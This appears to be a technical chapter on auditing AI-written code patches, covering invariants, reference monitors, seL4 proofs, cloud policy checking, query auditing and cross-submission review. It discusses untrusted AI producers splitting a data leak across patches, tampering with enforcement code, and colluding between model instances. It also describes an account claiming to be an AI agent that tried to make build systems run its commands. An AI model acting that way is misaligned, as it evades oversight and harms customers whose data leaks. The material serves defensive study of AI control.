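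Consumers also need to track which version has been audited. A full analysis examines a copy of the code taken when it starts. If the analysis takes a day and the team merges fifty patches in that time, the next nightly comparison has to start from that copy. If it starts from the version current when the analysis finishes, neither the analysis nor the comparison will cover those patches. A new policy rule also has no audited version until another full analysis has run, because earlier analyses didn't look for violations of it.

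A repair needs the same checks as any other patch. When Zhang, Park and colleagues had Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, repair the competition's flaws, 53 of its patches passed every automatic check. Experts who read them found that 20 were still wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests didn't cover.

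## System-level invariants

All the checks so far judge code before it runs. A consumer can also state a few conditions that the running system must always meet, and enforce them wherever the code came from. The log-and-upload policy could become this *system-level invariant*:

no data derived from customer records passes the network boundary

The invariant isn't stated in terms of patches, so the consumer can enforce it without knowing that two patches combined to break it. Because it includes the word "derived", it covers anything the service computes from a record, as well as copies of the record.

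### Three ways to keep the records inside

One method is to analyse the merged state. A static information-flow analysis traces data as Facebook's Zoncolan did, here from the customer database to the network. With both patches in the code, it finds the path

customer database → diagnostic log → nightly upload → vendor

and the consumer refuses the merge. Such an analysis can also find *implicit flows*, which reveal data without copying it. Suppose the service writes "code 7" to the log if any account is overdue and writes nothing otherwise. The log contains no record, but the vendor can work out whether anyone is overdue. The analysis detects this because a test of customer data decides whether the line runs.

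Another method attaches labels to data while the service runs. Everything from the customer database carries the label "customer", and the result of a computation carries the labels of all its inputs:

label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

A file takes on the labels of whatever the service writes to it. Until patch 1 logs its first record, the log has no label and the nightly upload goes through. After that, the log carries the label "customer" and the network boundary blocks the upload. The HiStar operating system enforces rules based on labels, but Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, knew of no formal proof that its implementation follows them.

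The bluntest method is to deny the service any outside connection. Nothing then has to recognise customer data, because the service can't send anything.

| Method | When it stops the leak | What else it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Before the second patch merges | Compliant patches that the analysis can't follow |
| Labels at run time | At the first upload after a record enters the log | The harmless timings in the same log |
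| No outside connection | At the first upload of any kind | Every upload, even one that contains only timings |

Labels and blocked connections also work when a setting, a date or unusual input activates dormant code, because they act when data is sent. But a bad combination of patches shows up as a failure in production instead of a rejected submission.

### The reference monitor

Both run-time methods need a component that controls what passes between the service and the network. This component is a type of *reference monitor*, which controls every access that a program makes to a resource. It monitors the running program, not the AI that wrote it. The idea comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). According to *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, that study examined, for the US Air Force, how to build a computer that stays secure no matter what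 hostile users do.

A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

1. Every access invokes it, with no way around it.
2. The programs and people it restricts can't tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A filter inside the nightly upload function would fail the first requirement, because another patch could open a connection elsewhere in the code. A filter in the service's own repository would fail the second if the producer can edit that repository. Label tracking has the most trouble with the third, because it has to follow every operation on data, which makes it much harder to verify than a rule that blocks all connections.

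### Which policies a reference monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can observe only the steps of the current run and can only stop it.

Such a mechanism evaluates each run separately, so it can only enforce a policy that each run satisfies or violates on its own. It can't enforce noninterference, which requires that secret inputs not affect what outsiders observe, because checking this requires comparing runs. The mechanism must also decide without information about later steps. Suppose the policy is that every customer who pays receives the service. Just after a payment, the run doesn't yet satisfy the policy and might end there. A mechanism that enforced the policy exactly would have to stop the run at the payment, before the service could arrive. A policy is therefore enforceable only if, whenever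 the beginning of a run violates it, every continuation does too. Finally, the mechanism must be able to reject a run that violates the policy after a finite number of steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

Stopping a service cannot enforce every safety property. "Every request gets an answer within five seconds" is a safety property, but if the service is stopped, any pending request will still miss the deadline. Basin (2012) refines Schneider's account to allow for events, such as the passage of time, that a mechanism can observe but not prevent.

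Enforcing noninterference therefore means replacing it with something stricter. Schneider gives the example of a rule for downloaded code, "no Send after FileRead", which needs only two states:

| State | The program reads a file | The program sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and move to the second state | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program |

For the company's service, the first column of actions would be reading a customer record. The service could then send messages only before it had read any record, so no message could depend on one. But it would probably read a record within seconds of starting and could send nothing after that.

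Labels let more through, but on their own they miss part of the "code 7" leak. If no account is overdue, the service writes nothing, so there is nothing to label. The log still goes out, and the vendor can infer from the missing line that no account is overdue. A rule that labels everything the program does after testing a record, including the upload, would prevent this but also block many harmless uploads.

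Schneider's limit does not apply to static analysis, because static analysis reads the program and can reason about all its runs. Researchers have proved that a mechanism that can insert or suppress actions, rather than only stop the program, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

Reference monitors do combine more reliably than certificates for components. If two of Schneider's mechanisms run together, they enforce both policies, because stopping more runs can never violate a safety property. The company can therefore add a spending limit to its ban on outside connections without rechecking the ban. But a system built from components that each satisfy generalised noninterference may not satisfy it.

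### What the seL4 theorems guarantee

The seL4 kernel is a reference monitor small enough to verify. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while a mainstream operating system has tens of millions (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). Programs on seL4 can use memory, communication channels and other objects only through *capabilities*. Each capability combines a reference to an object with rights over it, and programs can't forge one.

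In Sewell, Winwood and colleagues' *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), a policy is a graph whose arrows show which component may read from, write to or send messages to which. They prove two theorems about any single call to the kernel:

- *Integrity*: the call changes only what the policy allows the calling component to change.
- *Authority confinement*: if all rights in the system were within the policy before the call, they still are afterwards.

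Write I(s, t) for "the policy permits every change between states s and t". Sewell and colleagues also prove that

I(s₀, s₁) ∧ I(s₁, s₂) ⇒ I(s₀, s₂)

so the limit on changes holds over any number of calls. This is the same induction that justified whole-state certificates, with kernel calls in place of merges. It requires no knowledge of the component's code, which might be a complete Linux system with millions of lines. The producer can patch that code as often as it likes without invalidating the proof.

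Murray and colleagues prove confidentiality between *partitions*, which are isolated groups of programs. They assume that all application code is malicious and "acting in concert", so the theorem covers any combination of patches from any number of cooperating producers. Suppose two reachable states of the system agree on the scheduler's data, on the contents of a partition p, and on every partition that the policy allows to influence p within the next n steps. Then p's contents will be the same after n steps from either state, so the other partitions make no difference to p. This is a form of noninterference. The kernel could not enforce it merely by watching one run, but Murray and colleagues could prove it because they reasoned about all runs.

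| Proof | Effort | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| The C code matches its specification | About 25 person-years according to Murray and colleagues; 11 according to Heiser, who leaves out reusable frameworks | 200,000 |
| Integrity and authority confinement | About 10 person-months | 10,500 |
| Confidentiality | About 51 person-months | 27,756 |

About 23 of the 51 person-months went into removing choices that the specification left open. An implementation could make such a choice based on a secret, and programs might then observe the result. The researchers also found less obvious leaks while doing the proof. For example, seL4 deletes an object when its last capability disappears, so a component that deleted its own capability might learn whether another component still had one. The researchers now require an extra copy of every capability that crosses a boundary, stored where no component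 can reach it.

seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover information that leaks through timing. It assumes correct hardware and applies only after an initial program with complete authority has set up the partitions and removed itself. Heiser adds that the proofs still cover only one processor core. None of the verified configurations covers the kernel's startup.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but every class of unverified code has had small defects. The foundation's *seL4 News* reports that version 17.0.0 fixed problems in code outside the proofs, some of which Anthropic had reported. This is the project's own account, but it is what one would expect if the proofs are sound.

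The theorems enforce the policy graph, which may not express what the company wants. Suppose the company puts its service in one partition and the uploader in another, and allows only the uploader to use the network:

service → uploader → network

Both theorems hold, but the customer records still leak, because the graph permits the flow and seL4 doesn't distinguish customer records from other data. The company has to remove one of the graph's arrows or make the uploader a small, trusted component that passes on only timings and known error codes.

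Sewell and colleagues give a similar example, in which one terminal switches between two networks that must not exchange information. The terminal connects through an untrusted Linux router, and each router can reach only one of the networks. Each time the terminal changes networks, a small manager destroys the router and creates a new one. The integrity theorem limits what the router can do, but the manager has access to both networks, so someone has to verify its code separately.

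The carmaker NIO uses seL4 in its electric cars, but Heiser acknowledges that the kernel is hard to use. It has no file system, network services or device drivers, and most successful projects have involved its creators or people they trained. The company in the example would probably find its cloud provider's access controls more practical.

### Checking cloud access policies

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), an access policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources to certain users. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), describe Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into a formula. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the conditions of the "allow" statements, and D₁, D₂ and so on those of the "deny"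 statements, the policy becomes

(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

A solver can determine whether one policy permits anything that another doesn't. In one research example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read the whole course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Y allows everything X allows, but it also lets a stranger read the answers, because its only "deny" statement applies to students. Someone who checked only students and assistants could easily miss this.

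The consumer can turn this comparison into an invariant. Let M be the most that the company ever wants to permit, and let it accept a new policy P only if

P ⇒ M

Permissions never go beyond M, no matter how many changes producers submit or in what order. Checking this is very hard in the worst case, but Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova took less than 160 milliseconds to answer 99% of questions about real policies.

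Stedi, a software company, checks an invariant similar to the one in the log-and-upload example. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a checker the company built to help prove that Stedi's own accounts can never reach customer data.

Access policies, like code submissions, can each pass a separate check and still combine into a violation. Suppose the reporting service may not read customer records, but may change the instructions of a backup job that can. Each policy looks acceptable, but together they let the reporting service get the records through the backup job. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* makes the general point that finding such risks often requires analysing relationships between resources in different services.

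The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* presents a simplified version of Zelkova and argues that its formal guarantees are likely unnecessary for access policies. That may be true of honest mistakes, many of which are as crude as a misplaced wildcard. It is less convincing for an untrusted producer, which may choose a policy that an informal checker misjudges.

### Comparing privileges between versions

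A consumer can also compare a new version with the old one. If P_old and P_new describe what each version may do, the newly gained privileges are

P_new ∧ ¬P_old

The same comparison works for a software package. A tool can trace the package's calls down to operations such as opening a file or a network connection, list the operations each version can reach, and report the difference. A date-formatting library that gains network access deserves a close look, even if its diff is too long for anyone to read properly.

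In the log-and-upload example, the comparison lists patch 2's connection to the vendor as a new privilege. It lists nothing for patch 1, because the service could already read customer records and write to its log. If patch 2 was merged earlier, the reviewer of patch 1 gets no warning from the comparison. An empty list means the service has gained no new access, but it may still use its existing access differently.

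The company could catch more with a fixed rule that forbids any component from having both access to customer records and an outside connection. This would block the second patch, whichever order they came in, as long as the logger and uploader are in the same component. If they are separate components that share a log, neither has both privileges, so the rule has to cover everything that data can pass through on its way out.

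### Somebody has to think of the invariant

An invariant does not protect against a harm that nobody thought of. Knight Capital lacked controls that seem obvious now, such as comparing the orders that left its router with those that entered it.

AWS customers can block public access with one click because AWS defines "public access" precisely, without needing any information from them. D'Antoni (2024) explains in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* that a policy should normally name only a limited number of trusted parties, and any access beyond them counts as public. This definition can wrongly classify a policy as public if each internet address counts as a separate party, since one company's network may have 65,536 addresses.

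A tool can also show people what their existing rules permit. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the method behind AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which summarises a complicated policy as a short list of who has access. An engineer who would not have thought to write the rule "the old vendor must not read the log" may still notice the old vendor in the list.

Denying a service all access by default helps most. The company then has to list what the service needs, which is usually easier than listing everything that could go wrong. Default denial also stops unforeseen harms if they require access the service doesn't have.

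### Finding a rule that people can work with

Read strictly, the invariant for the log-and-upload example forbids patch 2 even without patch 1. A long customer record may take longer to process than a short one, so the timings in the log are "derived" from customer records. A rule that covered only exact copies would allow the timings, but it would also allow a summary of every customer's account.

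The usual answer is to allow specific exceptions through a trusted component. For instance, the component could release timings rounded to the nearest tenth of a second and error codes from a fixed list, and block everything else. Someone still has to judge how much these outputs reveal. This is much less work than reviewing every patch to the logger, but it has to be repeated whenever a team asks for another exception.

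If an invariant often blocks legitimate work, engineers who have to restore a failed service at night will want to switch it off, and it may not stay on for long. The company could first run the invariant without enforcing it, see what it would have blocked, and adjust it before enforcing it. During that trial, the company needs another safeguard against leaks, because it can't undo a leak.

### Keeping the producer away from the enforcing code

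The invariant is no safer than the rest of the codebase if the untrusted producer can patch the reference monitor, its policy, the data labels, the static analysis configuration, or the upper limit M. For example, a third patch could add the vendor to the list of approved destinations.

The consumer can keep all of these in a separate repository that the producer has no right to change, and run the reference monitor outside the service. seL4's authority confinement theorem proves this kind of separation for running programs. But the theorem holds only if the original policy doesn't give a restricted component full control over another, so the people who write that policy must also be outside the producer's control.

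A producer may have good reasons to request a change in permissions. The consumer could automatically accept requests that stay within M and send the others to a person. A request that only removes permissions can't expose more data, but it still needs some care because it could prevent the backup system from reading the records it is supposed to save.

The enforcing code will eventually need changes, as the fixes in seL4 17.0.0 show. If an AI model writes an update, the consumer should require a whole-state certificate for the reference monitor or have people read its code. Either is far more realistic for a monitor of a few thousand lines than for the whole service.

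### Harm that breaks no rule

A service with no outside connection can still delete customer records, alter them, or give staff wrong answers. Invariants that only restrict access don't prevent this harm if the service needs that access for its ordinary work. They also don't cover effects that the description of the system omits, such as timing in the description of seL4.

In a keynote abstract about verified components, Anjana Rajan similarly warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability" (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, 2026). A kernel can isolate every program as its proof requires, and the programs can still do the wrong thing.

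More invariants can reduce the damage. The company could limit the service to 100 deletions an hour and require it to keep the old version of every record it changes. A faulty or hostile patch could then delete at most 2,400 records a day, and staff could restore any altered records once they noticed the problem. But if the service is allowed to correct a customer's address, a rule about access can't prevent it from entering a wrong one, so someone has to examine what the code does with its access.

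## Auditing across submissions

System-level invariants stop only the harms that somebody foresaw. For other harms, a consumer can run a *cross-submission audit*, which means examining many patches together and judging their combined effect. Database designers have long faced a similar problem, because a set of individually harmless query answers can reveal a secret.

### Two permitted queries and one salary

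Suppose a company's staff database returns totals but blocks queries about individuals. An analyst asks for the total salary of all 200 employees, and the answer is 9,000,000 euros. She then asks for the total for everyone except the director, and the answer is 8,880,000. Each answer covers at least 199 people, but the difference between them is the director's salary, 120,000 euros.

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) calls this a differencing attack and uses it to show that restricting analysts to questions about large groups doesn't protect individuals. An obvious defence is *query auditing*, in which an auditor, usually a program, keeps all earlier questions and answers and refuses a new question if its answer would complete a disclosure. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* calls this online auditing. Offline auditing examines questions that already have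 answers, so it can only detect a disclosure afterwards.

An auditor's refusal to answer a question can itself reveal secrets. In one of Shmatikov's examples, an analyst learns that three secret numbers add up to 15, then asks for the largest. An answer of 8 is safe because many sets of numbers still fit. The answer would reveal all three numbers only if each is 5, but if the auditor refuses only in that case, the refusal reveals them too. The auditor can prevent this by deciding whether to answer using only what the analyst already knows. Since a total of 15 is compatible with three fives, it then refuses to give the largest number whatever the numbers are. As a result, it also refuses many questions that it could have answered safely. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another mechanism that avoids this leak, for mixed questions about sums, maxima and minima.

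The auditor also has to know what values the data can take. Suppose an analyst has learned these three sums of secret values:

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1

If the values can be any real numbers, many solutions exist and none of the four values can be determined. If each value must be 0 or 1, the only solution is x = y = 0 and w = z = 1.

Auditing can also be computationally hard. Krokhin (2008) identifies the kinds of statistical question that a fast algorithm can audit. For all other kinds, auditing is coNP-complete if a conjecture about constraint problems holds, so a fast general method is unlikely. Dwork and Roth add that if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether two queries form a differencing attack.

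An audit of patches has the same computational problem, because programming languages are at least as rich. The leak through refusals is less serious if the auditor decides from the code without consulting the customer records, but an untrusted producer can still learn something from a rejection about what the auditor looks for.

The auditor also needs to define what counts as suspicious. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, start from a "forbidden view", the part of a database that should have stayed confidential, and judge a whole batch of queries against it. They compare several definitions of a suspicious batch, which differ in how reliably they detect disclosure and how hard they are to check. For patches without a suitable invariant, an auditor could ask whether their joint effect goes beyond the purposes their producers gave. In the log-and-upload example, the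 stated purposes are to reproduce faults and to get vendor support. Neither purpose includes giving the vendor customer records, so the joint effect deserves an explanation even if no rule forbids it.

### A budget for privacy loss

*Differential privacy* avoids searching for dangerous combinations. It adds random noise to every answer, measures how much each answer could reveal about one person, and limits the total. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. Let x and x′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record, and M the procedure that produces the noisy answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set T of possible answers:

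Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T]

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. Changing one person's record can therefore make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

Suppose an analyst asks a medical database how many people have a certain condition, then how many people other than Mr X have it. The true answers differ by 0 or 1. At ε = 0.1 per answer, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each count, so the difference between the two noisy counts has a standard deviation of about 20 and reveals very little about Mr X.

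If every answer uses fresh noise, the probability of a whole series of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. The factors multiply, so the exponents add:

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε), for k answers

This is *basic composition*. 100 releases at 0.1 each add up to at most 10. That is a weak guarantee, since e^10 is about 22,000, but the company knows the limit in advance and can stop at 10 releases if it wants a total of at most 1.

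Adding privacy losses can give the wrong total if the outputs don't use fresh noise. In the XOR example, each output has a privacy loss of zero, but their combined loss is not zero because they share a random bit.

Basic composition is often pessimistic. If the company accepts a small probability δ that the limit fails, Dwork and Roth's *advanced composition* theorem gives the bound

√(2k · ln(1/δ)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

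For 100 releases with a privacy loss of 0.1 each and a δ of one in a million, the bound on total loss is about 6.3 instead of 10. The theorem holds even if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and even if the people who run different databases don't know about each other. In Dwork and Roth's example, Bob's data appear in 10,000 databases over his lifetime. If each database limits his loss to about 1/800, his total loss will almost certainly stay close to 1.

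A consumer of patches would like a guarantee that if each patch stays within a small allowance, the combined patches are safe, even if one producer planned the whole series. Reviewers could then work separately.

### Which properties of code add up

A budget works only if each patch can be given a score, and the sum of the scores is an upper bound on the harm the patches can do together. Some properties of code can be scored this way.

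| Property | Cost of a patch | What a limit on the total achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Extra euros it lets the service spend | Limits the money the service can lose this way |
| Privileges | New rights it grants | Limits the rights granted directly, but not what components can do by combining them |
| Outside connections | New destinations it adds | Limits how many outsiders can receive data, but not what they receive |
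| Disabled checks | Checks it turns off | Keeps a minimum number of checks running |
| Paths for customer records | No fixed cost | Nothing, because the cost depends on the other patches |

Limiting the number of disabled checks can work even when the harm doesn't grow in proportion to that number. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of faulty payments, so that together they miss 0.1%. Turning one off raises this to 1%, turning off a second raises it to 10%, and with all three off every faulty payment gets through. A limit of one disabled check therefore keeps the rate at 1% or below. As with the privacy budget, this relies on independence. If all three checks miss the same payments, turning off two of them makes no difference.

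The log-and-upload leak has no natural score per patch, because neither patch opens a path to the outside on its own. The company could assign one point for writing customer records to a new place and one point for sending data outside, and limit the total to one point. This would stop the leak, but it would also stop two harmless uploads. Semantic conflicts such as the stale price are even harder to score, because the score for a bulk update depends on whether somebody else has added a cache.

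### Screening one pull request at a time

When the combined effect of several patches differs from the sum of their individual effects, someone has to review them together. Most current screening examines patches one at a time. Datadog, a monitoring software company, receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week in its internal and public repositories. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes the company's screening system, BewAIre. A language model reads each pull request's diff and some details such as the author, classifies the request as benign or malicious, and explains any malicious verdict. Security engineers investigate the alerts.

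An early prototype raised false alarms on more than 10% of benign changes, which would be about 1,000 a week at Datadog's current volume. After six months of work on prompts and test data, the reported rate was 0.03%, or about three a week. The test set had only hundreds of pull requests, too few to measure such a low rate, so the figure is probably also based on experience in production. Lamb and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of benign changes cleared, so the system caught at least 87% of the malicious changes.

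*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a later version with two stages. A cheap model screens every diff, and a stronger model investigates only those flagged as suspicious. The stronger model can read other files, compare series of commits and look up the author's history. On 690 test diffs, the second stage cut false alarms from 17 to 0 and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%. That leaves one error, which must have been a missed malicious change, since there were no false alarms. Because the second stage receives only flagged diffs, it can correct the first stage's false alarms but can't catch malicious changes that the first stage missed.

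The logging patch and the upload patch would probably both pass the first stage, because each looks like routine work. The second stage could connect them by reading other commits, but it wouldn't run if both patches passed the first. The system also looks for malicious intent, which would be absent if both producers were honest. A joint audit would also examine the combined effects of patches, including those that passed their separate reviews.

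Comparing scans before and after each patch has the same limit. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, selected 675 security-related pull requests from the 33,596 that Xu and colleagues also studied. They ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on the code with each pull request applied and on the version it branched from. Of the 675, 104 (15.4%) added at least one new warning. The other 571 added none on their own, but the scans couldn't detect problems that arise only when two of them are both merged. Xu and colleagues found that overlaps between pull requests are common.

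### Fifty million pairs

The most direct joint audit would compare every patch with every other. For n patches, the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2, so a week's 10,000 patches make

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs

If the audit wrongly flags one harmless pair in a million, it raises about 50 false alarms. A team could investigate those in a week, although if only one pair breaks the policy, 50 of the 51 alarms will be false. At 0.03%, the rate Datadog reports for single changes, the audit would raise about 15,000 false alarms.

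A false-alarm rate of one in a million is also hard to establish. An auditor who tests n harmless pairs and sees no false alarms can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million pairs that are known to be harmless and raise no false alarms.

Computing costs are another limit. Doutre and colleagues estimate that the first stage costs 1.6 cents for a software package of 5,000 tokens. If a pair of diffs costs the same, screening every pair among a week's 10,000 patches would cost about $800,000. Checking pairs may not be enough, as the XOR example with three components showed. Those patches make about 167 billion groups of three, which would produce about 167,000 false alarms even at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

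One analysis of the merged state can replace all these comparisons if the policy covers the harm. Comparing patches is useful when no rule covers the harm and the complete set of changes is too long for anyone to read at once. Auditors then face the problem of deciding which patches to read together.

### Choosing which patches to read together

Suppose the consumer sorts 10,000 patches into 200 groups of 50 and compares patches only within each group. A group has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so the total is 245,000, or about 0.5% of all pairs. At one false alarm per million pairs, the audit raises about one every four weeks. Grouping is worthwhile only if dangerous combinations tend to fall within a group.

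| Group patches by | Does it put the log-and-upload patches together? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Yes, because one writes the log and the other reads it | Flows that the analysis can't see, such as data that passes through another company's service |
| Component | Only if the logger and uploader belong to the same one | Effects that cross component boundaries |
| Requester | Only if the same person or account asked for both | Accidents between different teams, and one party using several accounts |
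| Privilege | No, because patch 1 needs no new privilege | Harm through access that the service already had |

Grouping patches by shared data fits this leak best, but the groups can vary widely in size. Nearly every patch to an online service may touch its main database, which would put thousands of patches in one group. The consumer could divide that group by table or kind of record, but using smaller groups makes it more likely that two patches that belong together will be separated.

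Grouping submissions by requester reveals patterns that aren't visible within any single project. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent. Over a few days in early 2026, the account opened 16 pull requests in nine repositories belonging to six organisations, trying to make automated build systems run its commands. BewAIre flagged the two pull requests that the account sent to one Datadog repository. In the case that Doutre and colleagues describe, the first stage found a hidden command in the diff, and the second also noted that the account was seven days old and had no followers. If the individual changes had looked harmless, the account's full list of submissions might have been the best evidence against it.

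An auditor can compare two patches if any of the four groupings puts them together. A combination escapes comparison only if all four groupings separate its patches. With groups of 50, this gives at most 980,000 pairs a week, less than 2% of the total, and costs about $16,000 a week at the same price per pair. But a false-alarm rate of 0.03% would still produce nearly 300 false alarms a week, so flagged pairs would need a slower second check.

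### Records for an audit

Grouping by requester works only if the consumer knows who submitted each patch, and anyone can enter any name as a commit's author. In the 2025 compromise of tj-actions, a popular set of build tools, the attacker used a stolen access token and attributed the malicious commit to renovate[bot], a well-known program that updates dependencies. This made the commit look respectable at first, according to Lamb and colleagues. BewAIre's report listed the commit's missing signature among the warning signs.

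Datadog now requires a digital signature on commits from both people and bots. The signature ties a commit to a key, but someone who steals the key can still sign, so Datadog also gives its automated workflows credentials that expire quickly and permit only what each job needs.

*Provenance* is the record of where a patch came from and how it was made. For a patch from an AI model, it should include:

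- the model and its exact version
- the task and the person or program that set it
- the base that the model started from
- the files, messages and other patches that the model read.

The system that runs the model should write and sign this record, since an untrusted producer could give a false account of its own work.

Existing tools make it harder to change the history that an auditor relies on, though none of them establishes that a patch is harmless. With in-toto, a project specifies which steps its software must go through and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out, and a program checks that the records fit together. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build's provenance resists tampering. A *transparency log* is a list to which people can only add entries. Each published state of the list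 has a fingerprint that depends on all the entries so far, so anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint can detect a later deletion or alteration.

The auditor also needs a *privilege ledger*, a running account of what the accepted patches allow the service to do. In the log-and-upload example, it could look like this:

| Date | Change | Where customer records can be | What can connect to the outside |
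|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Audited state | Database | Nothing |
| 5 March | Patch 1 merges | Database, diagnostic log | Nothing |
| 20 March | Patch 2 arrives | Database, diagnostic log, vendor | Uploader |

A ledger with only the last column would have no new entry for patch 1. The column for customer records connects patch 1 to patch 2, and the entry for 20 March shows that patch 2 would send those records to the vendor. The consumer should work out the entries from the code, because the producer's description of patch 2 may mention only "diagnostics". If a later patch removes a privilege, the ledger should take it off the current total but keep the old entry, because an auditor may still need to know what the service could do in March.

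The same ledger can enforce a limit across submissions. If the company allows at most five outside destinations, each merge updates the total, and a person must approve the sixth. A cumulative review, which compares the code with the last audited state, can also check whether anything is missing from the ledger.

### Before or after the merge

An audit after the merge can't retrieve customer records that have already reached the vendor, just as offline auditing of a database can't undo an answer already given. A joint audit can instead run before each merge and compare the new patch with earlier patches in its groups. This covers every pair within a group, because one of the two patches always arrives second. With 980,000 pairs among 10,000 patches, a new patch needs 98 comparisons on average, which would cost about $1.57 at the price used above. The delay may matter more than the cost, especially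 if a person has to investigate an alarm while an urgent repair waits.

The hackerbot-claw incident shows that a command in a pull request can run before monitoring raises an alert. According to Hamsen and colleagues, Datadog's automated build system ran the account's command 17 seconds after it opened its first pull request, and BewAIre's alert arrived 16 seconds later. That command failed, but one from a second pull request succeeded and added a harmless commit to a side branch. Both commands ran without either pull request being merged, so even a pre-merge check could have come too late. Datadog's existing rules protected the main branch and released versions, and the workflow had no access to critical secrets.

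Audits after the merge are still useful because they can draw on knowledge that nobody had at the time. If the company learns in June that the vendor had a break-in, it can search the spring's patches for code that sends data to that vendor. If one patch turns out to be malicious, auditors can use provenance records to find the others from the same account or task. A later audit can also use a better model, or a definition of suspicious behaviour that didn't exist when the patches arrived.

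A bad combination can be hard to remove later. If other code depends on the nightly upload, deleting patch 2 may break that code, and the company would then have to write and review a repair. It therefore makes sense to audit patches that affect customer records or outside connections before they merge, and to leave changes that are easy to undo for a weekly audit. The ledger can help sort patches this way because it shows which ones change where customer records can be.

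## Several model instances as producers and reviewers

Grouping patches by requester works only if separate names belong to separate parties, which is often not the case with AI producers. A company can run hundreds of *instances* of one model, each with its own task and perhaps its own account, and use some to write patches and others to review them. Instances of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and they may work together without permission.

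### Four explanations for one commit history

Suppose one instance submits the logging patch and another submits the upload patch. There are four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Two unrelated tasks led to patches that leak records together | No contact, and fresh instances given the same tasks seldom repeat the leak |
| Shared error | Both instances made the same mistake, such as assuming that logs are harmless | No contact, but fresh instances repeat the mistake |
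| Authorised coordination | An operator divided one job between them | Instructions that cover the joint work |
| Collusion | They cooperated towards an end their operator had not authorised | Messages or recorded reasoning about a common aim that no instruction explains |

The commits can be identical in all four cases, so an investigator also needs provenance records. Even authorised coordination can break the policy, because an operator may approve both tasks without noticing their combined effect.

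When several agents make the same error, it is easy to mistake this for collusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents write programs from one specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

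One geometry mistake caused much of the overlap. Two conditions in the specification depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The agents made this mistake without communicating, in different languages and with different vendors' tools. If the same unusual mistake appeared in patches from three accounts, an investigator might well suspect that the accounts had coordinated.

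A baseline for chance helps to rule out coincidence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use one for pairs of programs. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the same T tests, and the failures are independent, they should share this many on average:

F₁ × F₂ / T

If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests independently, they should share 1.2 failures on average, and would share five or more only about once in 4,100 cases. Nogueira and colleagues tested code from twelve models on 224 problems, and on average 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. Such overlap is good evidence against coincidence but little evidence of contact, because some tests are harder than others and unconnected programs tend to fail the hard ones.

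A consumer can investigate a suspicious pair of patches by giving the same two tasks to fresh, isolated instances many times. If the leak keeps recurring, a shared error is the likely cause. But the test can't rule out collusion, since instances that reason alike might pursue the same unauthorised plan without communicating.

### Rules that depend on the number of authors

Whole-state certificates and enforced invariants protect as well against a thousand colluding producers as against one, but rules about a single account or session do not.

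| Check | One instance submits both patches | Two instances submit one each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state certificate | Blocks the second patch | Blocks the second patch |
| No customer data may cross the network boundary | Blocks the leak | Blocks the leak |
| No account may change both the logger and the uploader | Blocks the second patch | Allows both |
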